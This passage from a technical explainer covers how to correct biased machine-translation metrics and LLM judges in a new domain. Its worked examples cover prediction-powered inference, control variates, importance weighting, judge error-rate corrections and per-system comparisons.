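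As a follow-up that needs few labels, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new domain and checking the model on those. For a metric, 30 ratings chosen this way might expose a gross failure, but they would not estimate the average error in the new domain, because the most unfamiliar items are not typical of that domain.

### Unfamiliar images that looked typical

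A large distance in feature space between a network's vector for a new input and its vectors for the training data is another warning sign. A common measure is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new vector is from the centre of the nearest class of training vectors and gives more weight to directions in which those vectors vary little.

*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Tran examined 13 networks trained to classify skin lesions on labelled images from one collection, ISIC 2018, and found that images from another collection, PAD-UFES-20, lay closer than test images from the first. In one group of five networks, the median squared distance was 8.57 for the PAD-UFES-20 images and 13.50 for the ISIC 2018 test images. The distance separated the two collections with an AUC of about 0.40, where 0.5 is chance. Anyone using it as a safety check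 would have placed more trust in the predictions for the PAD-UFES-20 images.

The distance measure did not detect the difference between the collections, even though the vectors contained information about where each image came from. Tran trained classifiers on the same vectors to tell the collections apart, and they reached 0.72 to 0.81.

These networks are unusual because they were deliberately trained to represent the two collections similarly. For one ordinary network, which also differed in other ways, distance measures averaged 0.83 and the trained classifiers reached at least 0.97. COMET's training has no step that makes domains look alike, so distance measures may work better on COMET, but testers should first try them on a domain where the answer is known. Even a distance measure that works well detects only unfamiliar inputs, which the metric may still score correctly.

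Testers can also compare metrics with one another. If COMET scores one translation higher and chrF scores the other higher, at least one metric is probably wrong, so such pairs are good candidates for human rating. The disagreement does not show which metric is wrong or by how much. Agreement is only weak evidence that the metrics are right, because translation metrics share many of their errors. These shared errors also limit MintAdjust.

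### Correcting an average with 200 ratings

Suppose a company has 5,000 medical translations, and a metric gives them an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters score 200 of them, chosen at random. The raters' average for these 200 is 0.70 and the metric's is 0.61. The metric is 0.09 too low on the rated translations, so it is probably about 0.09 too low on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, build on this idea:

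**corrected mean** = metric mean on all outputs + mean of (human − metric) on the rated outputs

The corrected mean is 0.62 + 0.09 = 0.71. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regressions and other quantities. The correction works no matter how biased the metric is, as long as the rated outputs are a random sample and the metric was not trained on their ratings.

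The standard error is

√(variance of (human − metric) / *n* + variance of the metric / *N*)

where *n* is the number of rated outputs and *N* the number that only the metric has scored, close to 5,000 here. Suppose the metric's scores and the human scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20, and their differences have one of 0.15. The standard error is then √(0.15²/200 + 0.20²/5,000), or about 0.011. The ratings alone would give 0.20/√200, or about 0.014. Reaching 0.011 without the metric would take about 330 ratings, so the metric saves 130.

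In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already proposed a similar correction. Theirs uses a control variate, a quantity that varies with the one being estimated and whose average is already known:

corrected mean = human mean on the rated outputs + weight × (metric mean on all outputs − metric mean on the rated outputs)

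With a weight of 1, this is the same formula as before: 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.61) = 0.71. The metric's average is 0.01 lower on the rated translations than on the whole set, so the sample is probably slightly worse than the whole, and the human average of 0.70 is probably slightly too low. A biased metric can help because its bias cancels in the subtraction. How much it helps depends on how well it distinguishes better translations from worse ones.

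A weight of 1 is rarely the best choice. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data, so a metric that barely correlates with human ratings gets a weight near 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the ratings. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives a corrected mean of 0.707 and lowers the standard error to 0.010.

### When the gain is small

If the weight is right and there are many more unrated outputs than rated ones,

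**share of ratings saved** ≈ (correlation between the metric and the human ratings)²

A correlation of 0.7 therefore saves about half the ratings, but a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. The table gives the standard errors for the same 200 ratings at different correlations. With a weight of 1, a weak metric makes the estimate less precise than the ratings alone.

| Correlation with human ratings | Ratings alone | Corrected, weight of 1 | Corrected, best weight |
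|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0141 | 0.0069 | 0.0067 |
| 0.72 | 0.0141 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 |
| 0.40 | 0.0141 | 0.0157 | 0.0130 |
| 0.20 | 0.0141 | 0.0181 | 0.0139 |

Noise in the human ratings limits how much a metric can reduce the number needed, because it lowers the correlation between the metric and the ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.49, even a perfect metric reduces the number needed by only 49%.

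The method saved only 7% to 13% of the ratings when Chaganty and colleagues tested it on summaries and answers to questions. For the overall quality of summaries, the noise in the ratings was as large as the real variation in quality, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of ratings needed. Asking people to edit a summary instead of rating it reduced the noise to about a third of the variation in quality, but each edit cost $0.40 instead of $0.15, which outweighed the gain.

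Those experiments used word-matching metrics and a simple embedding metric, but recent judges don't always do much better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences on Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. If each answer wins half the time, that is a correlation of about 0.37, which saves about 13% of the human ratings. The paper proposes filtering the judge's preferences with a classifier that predicts which ones people would agree with.

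*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections for LLM judges on Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. It estimated how often people preferred Claude, using 10% of the human preferences, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. Without correction, the judges' 90% confidence intervals sometimes missed the true figure in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned correction removed the judges' bias and fixed this, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for a weight of 1. But the result was no more precise than using the human preferences alone, which by the standard formula would give an interval no wider than about 0.26.

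The more accurate the predictions, the fewer labels the correction needs. To show that over 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with the correction and 449 without it.

Very small samples cause another problem, because the same few ratings have to be used to estimate both the weight and the mean. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that for normally distributed data, the tuned correction beats the ratings alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 ratings but 0.24 for 20. They also show that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same ratings are used for both estimates. The tester can avoid this by splitting the ratings in half and using each half to set the weight for the other, but the threshold for 20 ratings then rises to 0.35.

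A metric's correlation with human ratings is often lower in a new domain, so the correction tends to save fewer ratings there, but the correction can still remove a large bias.

### Choosing which outputs to rate

The error of 0.09 is an average, and the metric may be much less accurate on some kinds of translation than on others. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 translations are long and the metric scores them 0.25 too low, while it scores the 4,000 short ones 0.05 too low. If the company saves time by having people rate only short translations, the correction is 0.05 and the corrected mean is 0.67 instead of 0.71. Rating more short translations would narrow the confidence interval, but the corrected mean would still be about 0.04 too low.

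An uneven sample doesn't bias the result if the tester knows how likely each output was to be chosen and weights the errors accordingly. Suppose people rate 100 long and 100 short translations, but only 20% of all the translations are long. The average error is 0.25 for the long ones and 0.05 for the short ones. The plain average of the errors is 0.15, which gives a corrected mean of 0.77. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09, and the corrected mean is 0.71 again.

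Rating more outputs from one group is worthwhile if the metric's errors vary most there. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that handles samples divided into groups and samples that focus on outputs where the judge is uncertain. It can also account for the cost of human and automatic ratings.

### Reusing old ratings

A team that can't collect new ratings may have old ones from another domain. Importance weighting gives more weight to old items that resemble the new ones:

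weight = how common such items are in the new domain / how common they are in the old one

Suppose long translations make up 5% of the old ratings and 20% of the new domain. Each old rating of a long translation gets a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each rating of a short one gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the metric scores long translations 0.25 too low and short ones 0.05 too low in both domains, its average error on the old data is 0.06. The weighted average is 0.09, which equals its average error in the new domain.

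Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives valid confidence intervals if the weights are known and people would rate a given item the same way in both domains. If the new raters are stricter, the corrected mean will be too high, and researchers can't detect the error from the old ratings.

Testers usually have to estimate the weights, which they can do with a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new items and gives an old item a probability *c* of being new, the item's weight is *c* / (1 − *c*). When the domains differ a lot, a few old items get nearly all the weight. For example, if 10 of 1,000 old ratings have a *c* of 0.99 and the other 990 have a *c* of 0.01, the weighted ratings are about as informative as 10 equally weighted ones. If none of the old items resemble the new ones, weighting can't help.

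Old ratings can mislead in another way if the new domain has a different mix of good and bad outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, deal with this for judges that mark answers right or wrong. A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The correction is

true share of right answers = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

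Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in both domains. In the old domain, 75% of answers are right, and the judge also accepts 75% because its two kinds of mistake cancel out. In the new domain, 50% are right, but the judge accepts 60%. Prediction-powered inference with the old ratings would add a correction of zero and give an estimate of 60%. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity instead gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, the true share.

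The formula assumes that the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often in both domains, but a change of domain may alter those error rates. Its estimates are also imprecise. In the Arena test of Chen and colleagues, the confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Arena data, and none gave a corrected estimate more precise than one from human ratings alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers would have to be correct at least 85% of the time to improve on human ratings alone.

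### Why the ranking stays wrong

Adding 0.09 to every score leaves the order of the translations unchanged. To compare translation systems, the company has to correct each system's average with ratings of that system's outputs. In the example, with 200 ratings per system, the difference between two corrected averages has a standard error of about 0.016, so a gap of less than about 0.03 could be due to chance.

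Using one correction for every system requires fewer human ratings, but it can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to multiple-choice biology questions from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The correct answers were known, so the true difference in accuracy between the two models was also known. A positive difference means that Gemma was more accurate.

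| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Error rates shared between the models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Separate tuned correction for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. The separate corrections got the direction of the difference right, but their interval did not contain the true difference.

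Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each system and not sharing a correction between systems if the number clearly differs. But similar values don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the judge showed no clear difference between the models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 0.089 behind when it was really 0.003 ahead.

### Rescaling and retraining

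A corrected average does not help with cut-offs, which apply to single outputs. For these, the company can fit a straight line to the 200 pairs of human and metric scores:

rescaled score = 0.70 + 0.72 × (metric score − 0.61)

Over all 5,000 translations, the rescaled scores average 0.707, the same as the tuned correction. But their standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the human scores, so too few translations would pass a high cut-off. Stretching the scores to match the human spread corrects this, but raises the typical error for a single translation from 0.14 to 0.15. No single conversion is best for every purpose, so Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tests separately whether rescaled judge scores have the right average, values for single items and distribution.

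Converting all scores with a single line of positive slope keeps the outputs in the same order, but using a separate conversion for each group can change it. In the earlier example, long translations would gain 0.25 and short ones 0.05, so some long translations would move ahead of short ones. But a group may be missing from the ratings. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which aims to reduce a judge's errors within groups, acknowledges that its method may not protect groups absent from the data used to fit it.

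Improving the order within a group requires retraining the metric or using a different one. Retraining needs more ratings than correcting an average, but 1,000 biomedical ratings were enough to improve COMET.

| Method | Ratings needed | Corrects the average | Corrects the order of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample from the new domain | Yes | No |
| Rescaling with one line | A random sample from the new domain | Yes | No |
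| Importance weighting | Old ratings of similar items | Only if people rate by the same standard | No |
| Judge's error rates | Ratings of right and wrong answers | Only if the error rates stay the same | No |
| Retraining | Usually many more from the new domain | Often, but needs checking | Partly |

After retraining, the team can't use the same ratings to correct the new metric's average, because the metric's errors will be unusually small on items it was trained on. The team can instead keep some ratings back, for example by training on 800 and correcting with the other 200. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every rating for both training and correction. The team divides the ratings into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and measures its error on the part left out. In the paper's simulations, this gave narrower confidence intervals than using half of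 the ratings for training and half for correction.
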